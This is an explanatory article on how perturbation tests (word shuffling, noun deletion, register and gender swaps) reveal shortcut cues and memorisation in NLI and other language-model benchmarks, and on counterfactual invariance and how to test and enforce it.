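A model that still answers "Mercury" to "Which is closest to the?" must have got the answer from something other than the meaning of the question. High accuracy is therefore a warning sign after an edit that removes the question's meaning, though it is desirable after a typo. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of edit and counted only correct answers could rank the model with the worst shortcuts highest.

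### Word salad

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this with nine edits meant to destroy the meaning of a text. Some only reorder the words, for example by sorting them alphabetically or shuffling them until no two neighbours remain together. Others delete, repeat or replace the half of the words that matter least to the model's prediction. Crowd workers judged between 80% and 100% of the edited texts meaningless, depending on the edit, compared with 8% of the originals.

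RoBERTa correctly labelled the NLI hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" as entailed, with a probability of 0.99. When the words were sorted alphabetically, so that the hypothesis began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking", the probability was still 0.97. Across MNLI, RoBERTa kept its original label for 79% of the sorted hypotheses, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Its average confidence was about 95%. Crowd workers did the same task on destroyed texts and were told to reconstruct them as best they could. They labelled only 35% correctly, compared with 77% of the originals.

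Some of the nine edits are better evidence than others. The deletion edit keeps the words that most influence the model's prediction, so the prediction is likely to stay the same. Shuffling doesn't have this problem. A model trained only on shuffled film reviews classified 92.0% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% for one trained on normal reviews.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) also shuffled words in *Out of Order*. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, where chance is 50%, models kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions. One model still classified "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" as a duplicate of another question after its words were reordered. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance.

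*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for MNLI items RoBERTa labelled correctly in the normal word order, it also labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly. The paper also reports that 98.7% of items have at least one word order for which RoBERTa gives the right label. This figure is less useful because Sinha and colleagues tried 100 orders per item, and a program that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once. Two NLI experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled items, all of which Sinha and colleagues had picked because RoBERTa labelled them correctly.

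These models had to choose a label and couldn't mark a text as nonsense, so guessing from the remaining words was reasonable. Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa that option by training it with a fourth label, "invalid". It then recognised 97% of the destroyed MNLI texts, while its accuracy on normal ones fell only from 87.3% to 85.4%. The models of 2021 could therefore learn to reject nonsense. But having to choose a label doesn't explain why their guesses were right so often, and that accuracy suggests they used shortcuts.

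### Deleting a whole class of words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words, such as all nouns or all verbs, whereas shuffling keeps every word and lets a reader reassemble the sentence. Without nouns, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, which is still far above chance. They took this as a sign that the dataset was flawed, since BERT must have been able to predict the label without the full meaning.

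Some of the correct answers are easier to explain than others, because deleting nouns doesn't always remove the information the task needs. BERT correctly labelled "Every single is a." as contradicting "To be sure, not all are." A reader could do the same, because "every" and "not all" conflict whatever the missing nouns were. Film reviews are an even clearer case. A follow-up paper, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), includes a review that became "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is no longer a sentence but is obviously negative. Without nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy on reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%. Judged by a simple word list, about half of the reviews it got right still expressed the right sentiment.

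The researchers therefore needed a dataset with fewer cues for comparison. They used ANLI, or Adversarial NLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built in three rounds:

1. A worker received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but was meant to make a model choose a different one.
2. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones.
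3. Other people checked the hypotheses that fooled the model. Only confirmed ones could enter the test set.
4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started the next round.

A cue that reveals the label helps the model answer correctly, so this process tends to filter out hypotheses with familiar cues. Some cues remain, because a RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.0% on the first round and 41.5% on the third, both above the 33.3% expected by chance.

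When Talman and colleagues deleted the nouns from the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7%, a far larger drop than BERT's on MNLI. The difference fits the idea that MNLI contains more cues than ANLI. But ANLI also has longer premises, mostly from Wikipedia, and many of its items depend on names, dates and quantities, so its nouns may matter more.

### How much current models retain

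Language models might instead keep their accuracy because they have seen the test, since they train on huge amounts of web text that may include it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the earlier experiments with eight language models, and also tested RoBERTa and similar small models that had trained on each task. The study's 19 edits include deleting one word class, keeping only certain classes, shuffling words singly or in short runs, and removing the premise.

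Because the systems start from different scores, the study measures the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_pert − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*),

where *s*_clean is the score on the original items, *s*_pert the score on the edited ones and *c* the score expected from guessing. An *R* of 100 means that the edit did no damage, and an *R* of 0 means a fall to chance.

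RoBERTa scored 87.8% on the original MNLI items, 54.5 points above the 33.3% expected by chance with three labels. Its *R* without nouns was 72, meaning it kept 72% of that margin, or about 39.2 points. Its accuracy on sentences without nouns was therefore about 72.5%.

| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI *R* without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI *R* without nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
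| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answers directly retained 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger retained only slightly more on each test. Shuffling single words produced the same contrast in the six language models for which the study reports results, which retained 32–52% on MNLI and 2–26% on ANLI. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

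### Correcting for a favourite answer

Deleting words can also push a model towards one answer. When nouns were removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of them, up from 52% on the originals. Plain accuracy then doesn't separate how much the model can still infer about each item from how strongly it leans towards one label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separate them by averaging the model's score for each label over all the edited items, then subtracting that average from each item's score before picking the highest label. Suppose a model gives "neutral" an average score of 0.70 and the other two labels 0.15 each. On one item it gives 0.60 to neutral, 0.30 to contradiction and 0.10 to entailment, so its uncorrected answer is neutral. After the subtraction, the scores are −0.10, +0.15 and −0.05, so the corrected answer is contradiction. The model scored contradiction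 well above its average on this item, and the correction recovers that information without using the right answers.

The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI from 22% to 49%. On plain accuracy, the model would have seemed to lose most of its ability, but much of that loss was a shift in its default answer. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't supply the scores that the correction needs, so these two models' figures are probably too low. Mistral is at the bottom of the 36–72% range, and without it the range on MNLI would start at 47%.

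### Memorised items or surviving cues?

The results on MNLI have two main explanations. The models may have seen the test items in training and recognise them even with words missing, or the remaining words may contain cues to the label, such as the negation words that Gururangan and colleagues linked to contradiction. If memorisation is responsible, accuracy should fall less on items that appeared in the training data than on other items. If cues are responsible, accuracy should fall least on items whose label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and that advantage should disappear when an edit deletes the cue.

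OLMo's developers publish the kind of text it trains on, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for runs of 13 words from the tests. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI. Models nevertheless retained less of their accuracy on ANLI. Only 1–4% of the long hypotheses from either test had matches, which suggests that the training data contain the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI but not the test items themselves.

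They also compared items whose premises appeared in that text with those whose premises did not, across four models, four test sets and five edits. In 7 of the 80 comparisons, the difference was larger than sampling error would easily explain. About four such differences would be expected by chance, and the seven were not all in the same direction. On average, the difference was less than one point.

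This is decent but limited evidence against memorisation. The searchable text is the previous OLMo version's training data, and it is only a stand-in for what Qwen and Muse Glimmer trained on. Searching for exact matches also misses reformatted copies. Most importantly, a model that has read a premise on Wikipedia hasn't necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label, and the search found too few hypotheses to test whether the models had seen whole items.

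The evidence for cues is more direct. As in the 2018 work, a simple classifier given only the hypotheses divided MNLI into "easy" items, which it got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. With the nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points after shuffling and 18.1 points without the premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

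The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs remained. That edit deletes function words, including "no", "not" and "never", and the same three models then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points *more* on easy items. This reversal would be unexpected if the easy items were just more robust in general.

The results for adverbs, a class that includes "not" and "never", support the same conclusion. Deleting nouns reduced performance much more on ANLI than on MNLI, but deleting adverbs reduced it more on MNLI. With adverbs deleted, the four open-weight models retained 73–77% of their original performance on MNLI and 82–84% on ANLI.

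The other five language models showed no consistent difference between easy and hard items on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed. These models may use cues that a simple classifier doesn't detect, or they may have memorised some of MNLI, which nobody outside the companies that trained them can check.

### 368 items that no model had seen

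To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote a new test with premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote one set of hypotheses following MNLI's instructions and examples, and another in which they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items where the labels agreed. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues, along with 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same article.

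The two styles differed as planned, with the hypothesis-only classifier scoring 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the others. If the models had only memorised MNLI, they should retain little on either style. The table gives *R* for both.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
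| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, and about as much as they had on MNLI itself. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Models also did better on the cue-free items with only nouns and verbs than with everything except nouns, as one would expect if they were using the content of the sentences, but on the MNLI-style items they did better with everything except nouns.

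This crossover is the best evidence in the study because it is hard to explain unless models get much of the answer from the small words in MNLI-style hypotheses. The MNLI-style items have shorter hypotheses and may be easier, but easier items should hold up better under both edits.

The size of the effect is less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap without nouns is only four points, which could be noise with so few items. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement isn't eight independent confirmations. Most items had only one annotator. Since language models wrote the hypotheses, the MNLI-style items may exaggerate MNLI's cues, as Proebsting and Poliak found with SNLI. The classifier did score 11 points higher on these items than on MNLI.

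Cues also explain only part of the performance that remains. On the cue-free items, models still retained 37–57% when nouns were removed, well above the 14–29% on ANLI. Some of that may come from subtler cues, and some from words such as "every" and "not all" that actually determine the answer.

### Other ways to answer from what remains

A model may also know the answer already. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from the evidence passages in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and left the questions intact. On the yes-or-no questions, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance with no passage. A classifier given only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably knew the biology rather than relying on cues in the wording. Such knowledge isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, but it makes the test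 a poor measure of how well the models read the passages.

Another possibility is that a strong model repairs its input before answering. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could restore scrambled text almost perfectly. Repair should be much easier when all the original words are present. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given worked reasoning for competition maths problems still extracted 62–90% of the answers when the words were in random order, but at most 3% when random words replaced the original ones. A model may therefore pass a shuffling test by unscrambling the text, but this explanation is less plausible for sentences with no nouns.

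Models can even infer a missing question from its answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 picked the right option for 55.7% of a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning shows a mixture of methods. One model used a shortcut, choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. Others ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

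Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but editing the options can test whether it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked "car engine" as the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model no longer chose the right option.

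*BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction to check tests. It flags a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the real one. A similar check would improve noun-deletion tests. Researchers could ask the model to restore the missing words, then look separately at items where it gave the right label but restored the sentence incorrectly.

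### One reasoning model breaks the pattern

Grok 4.7 retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI when nouns were removed. For the other models in the November 2026 study, the MNLI figure was 1.6 to 4.9 times the ANLI figure. Grok 4.7 was the only model tested that reasons before it answers, so reasoning may free a model from MNLI's cues, but one model is not enough to establish this.

The evidence for that is thin. Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, so sampling error could easily shift its MNLI figure by ten points. Its scores are also not corrected for a tendency to favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's uncorrected *R* on MNLI was 22%, so a missing correction alone can hide most of a model's advantage on that test. On the new items, Grok behaved like the other models. It retained more on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, and among the MNLI-style items it lost 22.7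 points less on those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest.

A fair test of whether reasoning helps models answer from incomplete text would run several models on the same edited items with reasoning on and off. Balepur and colleagues did this on multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed, and reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

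## When does passing a perturbation test rule out a spurious correlation?

Passing a perturbation test is evidence against a spurious correlation only if the edits changed the cue in question. Even then, how to interpret the result depends on what else the edits changed and whether the correct answer stayed the same.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from tests in which a researcher changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and expects the same verdict. Let *X* be the text and *Z* an attribute that should not affect the answer, in this case the cuisine. *X*(*z*) is the text we would have seen if *Z* had had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

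*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*,

leaving aside texts that occur with probability zero.

Nobody observes both sides of this equation. A customer who ate at a Mexican restaurant wrote one review, and the review of an otherwise identical Indian meal doesn't exist, so a person or program has to write a substitute. A perturbation test is therefore a sample of pairs *X*(*z*) and *X*(*z′*), and it provides evidence only about the attributes that differ within the pairs. If the edits change only the cuisine, they provide no evidence about the reviewer's dialect.

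Passing is also limited evidence about the attribute that the edits do change. Swapping Mexican food for Indian food doesn't test how the model responds to Ethiopian food. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs changes the model's answer, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A search attack tries many more versions of each text, but only from its list of permitted replacements, so it tests the same attribute more thoroughly without testing others.

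### A classifier that only detects formality

Suppose a program screens 1,000 funding proposals, half of which deserve approval. It approves a proposal exactly when the language is formal, and formality matches merit in 90% of the proposals.

| | Deserves approval | Does not deserve approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 450 | 50 |
| Casual | 50 | 450 |

The program is right about the 450 good formal proposals and the 450 bad casual ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Here is how it would do on four perturbation tests:

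| Edit | Answers that change | Accuracy on the edited proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | 0% | 90% |
| Synonyms that keep the tone | 0% | 90% |
| Same content in the opposite register | 100% | 10% |
| Opposite merit in the same register | 0% | 10% |

The program looks perfectly robust to the typos and synonyms by every measure. Its accuracy does not drop, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%, and its brittleness is zero because it gets either every version of a proposal right or every version wrong. Adding more typos or synonyms would not change these figures.

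Rewriting the proposals in the opposite register doesn't change their merit, but it reverses every decision. Only the 100 answers that were wrong are now right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Accuracy would also be 10% on a new batch of unedited proposals in which formality and merit agreed only 10% of the time. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) report a smaller drop of this kind in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. When they reversed the link between register and emotion, Llama 3-8B's score for recognising emotions fell from 0.735 to 0.421 out of 1.

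Real synonym tests are harder to interpret because a synonym can shift the tone. Replacing "purchase" with "buy" makes a sentence slightly less formal, so a classifier that measures formality on a scale would change a few borderline answers. A tester could easily dismiss those changes as noise.

The test in the last row, which works like the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, is the most useful in practice because nobody has to suspect formality beforehand. But the result wouldn't identify the cause, since any other cue the editor left in place could produce the same errors. The test also fails if the tone changes along with the merit, which could easily happen if a language model rewrites the proposals.

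### Failed tests without a shortcut

A failed typo test is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a typo can damage a word that the model was right to use. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put typos into sentences from film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.0% after one typo in the word with the most influence on its prediction, but only to 91.7% after one in the word with the least. In one sentence, "inspire" became "inspird", which BERT splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The sentence's sentiment did depend on "inspire", so BERT was right to use the word but could no longer recognise it. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that models that read most words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such errors.

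A model can also fail a test that targets a specific attribute without being especially sensitive to that attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, which on its own looks like gender bias. But when they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, about seven fewer.

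The problem is that nobody can edit an attribute without also editing words. Changing "he" to "she" alters the gender, but it also alters the tokens and how common the phrasing is. Yang and colleagues borrow a term from epidemiology and call each edit a compound treatment. To separate the attribute from the wording, they compare each edit with a baseline:

1. They make the targeted edit and count the share of tokens that it changes.
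2. A language model paraphrases the original text, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. They measure how far each of the two edits moves the answers of the model under test.
4. A statistical test checks whether the targeted edit moves them further than the paraphrase.

Perturbations need to alter a similar share of tokens to be comparable, because altering more tokens can change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%.

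They then repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. Across two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline. All five involved exaggerated, expressive language and the smaller model. Rerunning the same prompt would not have been an adequate baseline, because 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with paraphrases.

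These results don't show that the models ignore gender. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, and paraphrasing a medical text may change its meaning, which would make the baseline too demanding. But the method can detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

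In the same paper, Qwen3-32B would pass a test that only counts changed answers, even though its predictions depend on gender. The model read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Gender swaps overall changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, and swaps from male to female changed few answers. But swaps from male to female consistently lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer because the model was usually very sure of it. If the model had considered both jobs equally likely, the same shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

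### Correlation and effect can come apart

Researchers can't replace the edits with a search for words that predict the label, as Eisenstein shows with a toy grammar. The grammar produces short restaurant reviews, each with a dish and a verdict, and a number *α* between −1 and 1 controls how closely the two are associated.

| Review | Probability | With *α* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza, praise | (1 + *α*)/4 | 0.4 |
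| Sushi, complaint | (1 + *α*)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza, complaint | (1 − *α*)/4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi, praise | (1 − *α*)/4 | 0.1 |

With *α* = 0.6, pizza appears in half of the reviews, and four-fifths of those are positive:

*P*(praise | pizza) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

In general, a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + *α*)/2. But the verdict depends only on the rest of the sentence. "The pizza turned out to be delicious" stays positive if we replace the pizza with sushi. A model that learned to associate pizza with praise would do well on these reviews and badly in a town where *α* is −0.6, so only a fifth of pizza reviews are positive. Swapping the dishes would show that the model relies on this association.

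Eisenstein's second case is the reverse, an effect without a correlation. Suppose praise and complaints are equally common, and reviewers use a negation in half of each.

| Sentence | Verdict | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pizza is delicious. | Praise | 0.25 |
| The pizza isn't disappointing. | Praise | 0.25 |
| The pizza is disappointing. | Complaint | 0.25 |
| The pizza isn't delicious. | Complaint | 0.25 |

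Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the verdict, so a search for suspicious correlations would find nothing. But changing "isn't" to "is", or "delicious" to "disappointing", reverses the verdict every time. A model whose predictions didn't depend on these words could do no better than guess.

Eisenstein was responding to a proposal from 2021 that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In realistic data, nearly every word, including both "amazing" and "pizza", correlates with the label at least slightly, so the proposal gives no way to choose between them. He concludes that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task. Somebody therefore has to decide before a perturbation test which edits should not change the answer.

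### When the answer should change

Joshi and colleagues make that decision more systematic by asking two things about a feature and a label:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature in a text that has both the feature and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the label would appear if we added the feature to a text that has neither.

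A director's name is rarely necessary or sufficient for a film review to be positive, whereas "not" is often necessary for a contradiction in NLI but rarely sufficient. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction.

Changing the director's name should therefore leave the model's answer the same, while changing "not" to "also" should change it. A model that kept answering "contradiction" after the second change would pass an invariance test but be wrong. To detect a model that answers "contradiction" *whenever* it sees "not", a test has to keep "not" in place and change the words around it until the correct label is different.

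Tests that put a feature in a new context are harder to interpret, because the new context may be difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues compared two tests of RoBERTa's reliance on word overlap. On pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, the model was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% of the time on similar pairs from MNLI. The HANS result suggests a serious shortcut, while the MNLI result suggests a minor one. But HANS also requires understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the extra errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar.

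An attribute can be irrelevant to one request and essential to another. A user's gender, for example, shouldn't affect help with a spreadsheet but may affect medical advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if they need different ones, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. They trained for invariance only on the invariant pairs. They developed the labelling rules with experts but acknowledge that the rules rest on value judgements others may dispute.

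Their definition must also be looser than Veitch and colleagues'. Two free-form answers will almost never match word for word, so they require only that the advice, assumptions and tone have roughly the same distribution under both prompts, which is much harder to check than a yes or no answer. With one method, they trained a small Qwen model to predict the same next words under both prompts. The model then did well on fairness tests with fixed answer options, but in longer answers it inserted remarks about the user's group, and its responses to the two prompts diverged. Language models judged these longer answers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but passing a multiple-choice test is clearly not enough to establish invariance in conversation.

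Invariance can also reduce accuracy, even where it seems reasonable. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful. We may not want the prediction to depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. But enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A fully invariant model has to ignore any detail that results from the enthusiasm.

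### Checks that need no edited text

It is hard to rewrite thousands of texts well in another register or with the opposite sentiment. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that an invariant model must produce on unedited texts. Checking for these patterns requires a label for *Z* on each text, such as "formal" or "casual", but no counterfactual versions.

The right pattern depends on whether the label influences the text, as when a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, or the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. In the table, *Y* is the correct label and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

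| How the data arose | What an invariant model must satisfy |
| --- | --- |
| The label shapes the text | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *Y* |
| The text shapes the label, and a hidden common cause links *Y* and *Z* | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* |
| The text shapes the label, and *Y* and *Z* are linked only by which texts entered the dataset | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *Y* |

The third row also requires the correlation to be purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text affected by *Z* would add nothing to a prediction based on *Z* itself and the rest of the text.

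Suppose a funding proposal's merit shapes its text, so the first row applies. We then compare formal and casual proposals of equal merit. Among the 500 that deserve approval, the program approves all 450 formal ones and none of the 50 casual ones, so it fails the check as badly as possible. We needed only a label for each proposal's register to find this out.

Checking for the wrong pattern can fail a program that makes no mistakes and never considers tone. Such a program would approve 450 of the 500 formal proposals and 50 of the 500 casual ones. Its decisions are correlated with formality overall, so it would fail the check in the second row. Within each level of merit, it makes the same decisions for formal and casual proposals, so it passes the correct check.

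This also makes the first check suitable for words like "not". A perfect NLI model depends on "not", so it isn't invariant to the word, but it labels every true contradiction correctly whether or not the example contains it. The check detects unequal error rates, which are a fault whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary.

Veitch and colleagues also used the patterns in training, by penalising BERT for departing from them. In one experiment, they planted a cue in clothing reviews by altering common words, for example writing "thexxxxx" for "the". Editing the cue changed 1.4% of the model's labels with the penalty that matched the structure of the data, and at best 2.8% with the other penalty. In a test on unaltered reviews, the task was to recognise clothing, and sentiment was irrelevant. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives in that test.

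The matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. An ordinary model learned to use sentiment to predict helpfulness votes, and its accuracy fell below chance on test data in which the correlation was reversed. Models with the right penalty did much better on that data, though they did somewhat worse on data like that used in training, because they no longer benefited from the correlation. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the data, the invariant model that does best in training is also the best invariant model wherever only the spurious link has changed.

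### Why passing these checks is not proof

Every invariant model passes these checks, but some models that aren't invariant also pass, because the checks compare groups of texts, while invariance requires the output for each text to stay the same when *Z* changes. Suppose a program approves formal reviews of pizza and casual reviews of sushi, and rejects all others. If the two dishes are equally common in every group, the program approves half of the formal reviews and half of the casual ones, whatever their true label. It therefore passes both checks, even though rewriting any review in the other register changes its decision.

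*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a similar construction with a coin flip. It proves that independence alone puts no limit on how often a change in *Z* alters a prediction, so a model could pass the independence checks and still change every answer when *Z* changes.

That worst case requires a program that approves exactly half of each group, which would make it useless as a classifier. The formula in their simplest example implies a much tighter limit for accurate models. Suppose a program approves 90% of good formal proposals and 90% of good casual ones, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Changing the register can then alter at most 20% of its decisions on good proposals, because it would reject at most 10% only when formal and another 10% only when casual. Passing the check is therefore real evidence for an accurate model, though 20% is still a lot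 of people to treat differently because of their tone.

The checks can also miss an effect because of gaps in the data. If no proposal in the dataset is written in legal jargon, the checks can't show how the model treats it. An unrecorded factor that influences both the register and the text can also cancel out an effect of the register in the averages. Veitch and colleagues regard such gaps as unavoidable without counterfactual texts.

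Fawkes and Evans also question whether exact invariance is a realistic goal. They prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it ignores everything that *Z* affects. If the register affects every word of a text, only predictors that always give the same answer are exactly invariant. But "almost all" has a technical meaning, and language may be one of the exceptions, because a careful rewrite in another register keeps the content by design. In practice, it is probably more useful to aim for predictions that change rarely and only slightly.

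### Averaging over the edits

If a model relies on a known shortcut, edits can help to correct its answers as well as to expose the fault. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, published a way to do this in October 2026 that needs no retraining. For each text *x*, an editor writes one version for every value *s* of the shortcut, such as a formal and a casual version. The model judges each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

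*f*ᵥᵥ(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*x*) *M*(version of *x* with value *s*),

where *M* is the model's probability for the label and the weights *w*ₛ(*x*) add up to 1. The original register no longer matters, because every proposal goes through the same two versions. The average is therefore invariant to the shortcut, provided that the edits change nothing else and the weights don't depend on the original register.

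Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, but some predict better than others. Matton and colleagues prove that the ideal weight for each value of the shortcut is the probability that a training text with this content had that value. If 80% of the training texts with similar content were formal, the formal version should get a weight of 0.8.

The difficulty is that these weights depend on training data which the user usually can't see. In general, nobody can work them out from the trained model and a set of unlabelled test texts. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why. A model gives the formal version of a proposal a 90% chance of deserving approval and the casual version a 10% chance. At least two training sets could have led to this:

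| | Training set A | Training set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of good proposals that were formal | 90% | 50% |
| Share of bad proposals that were formal | 10% | 1.2% |
| Ideal weight for the formal version | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ideal prediction from the content alone | 50% | 18% |

In set A, a formal tone is as strong a sign of merit as a casual tone is of its absence. In set B, a formal tone is very strong evidence of merit, while a casual tone is much weaker evidence of its absence. The model makes the same two predictions in both cases, but the best estimate of the proposal's merit is 50% in set A and 18% in set B. New proposals without labels generally can't show which estimate is right, because the link between tone and merit may have changed since training.

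Matton and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. One is to weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. These weights are ideal if the model's probabilities match its training data and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. A clumsy edit would break the second condition by making one version less probable for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

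The other way is to weight every version equally. Under their assumptions, each value of the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the content. Equal weights then rank the texts in the same order as the ideal weights would, from least to most likely to deserve the label. The probabilities may still be wrong, as for training set B, where equal weights give 50% instead of 18%. The ranking is good enough for choosing the best 100 proposals, but the probabilities aren't good enough for deciding which ones have at least an even chance of being good.

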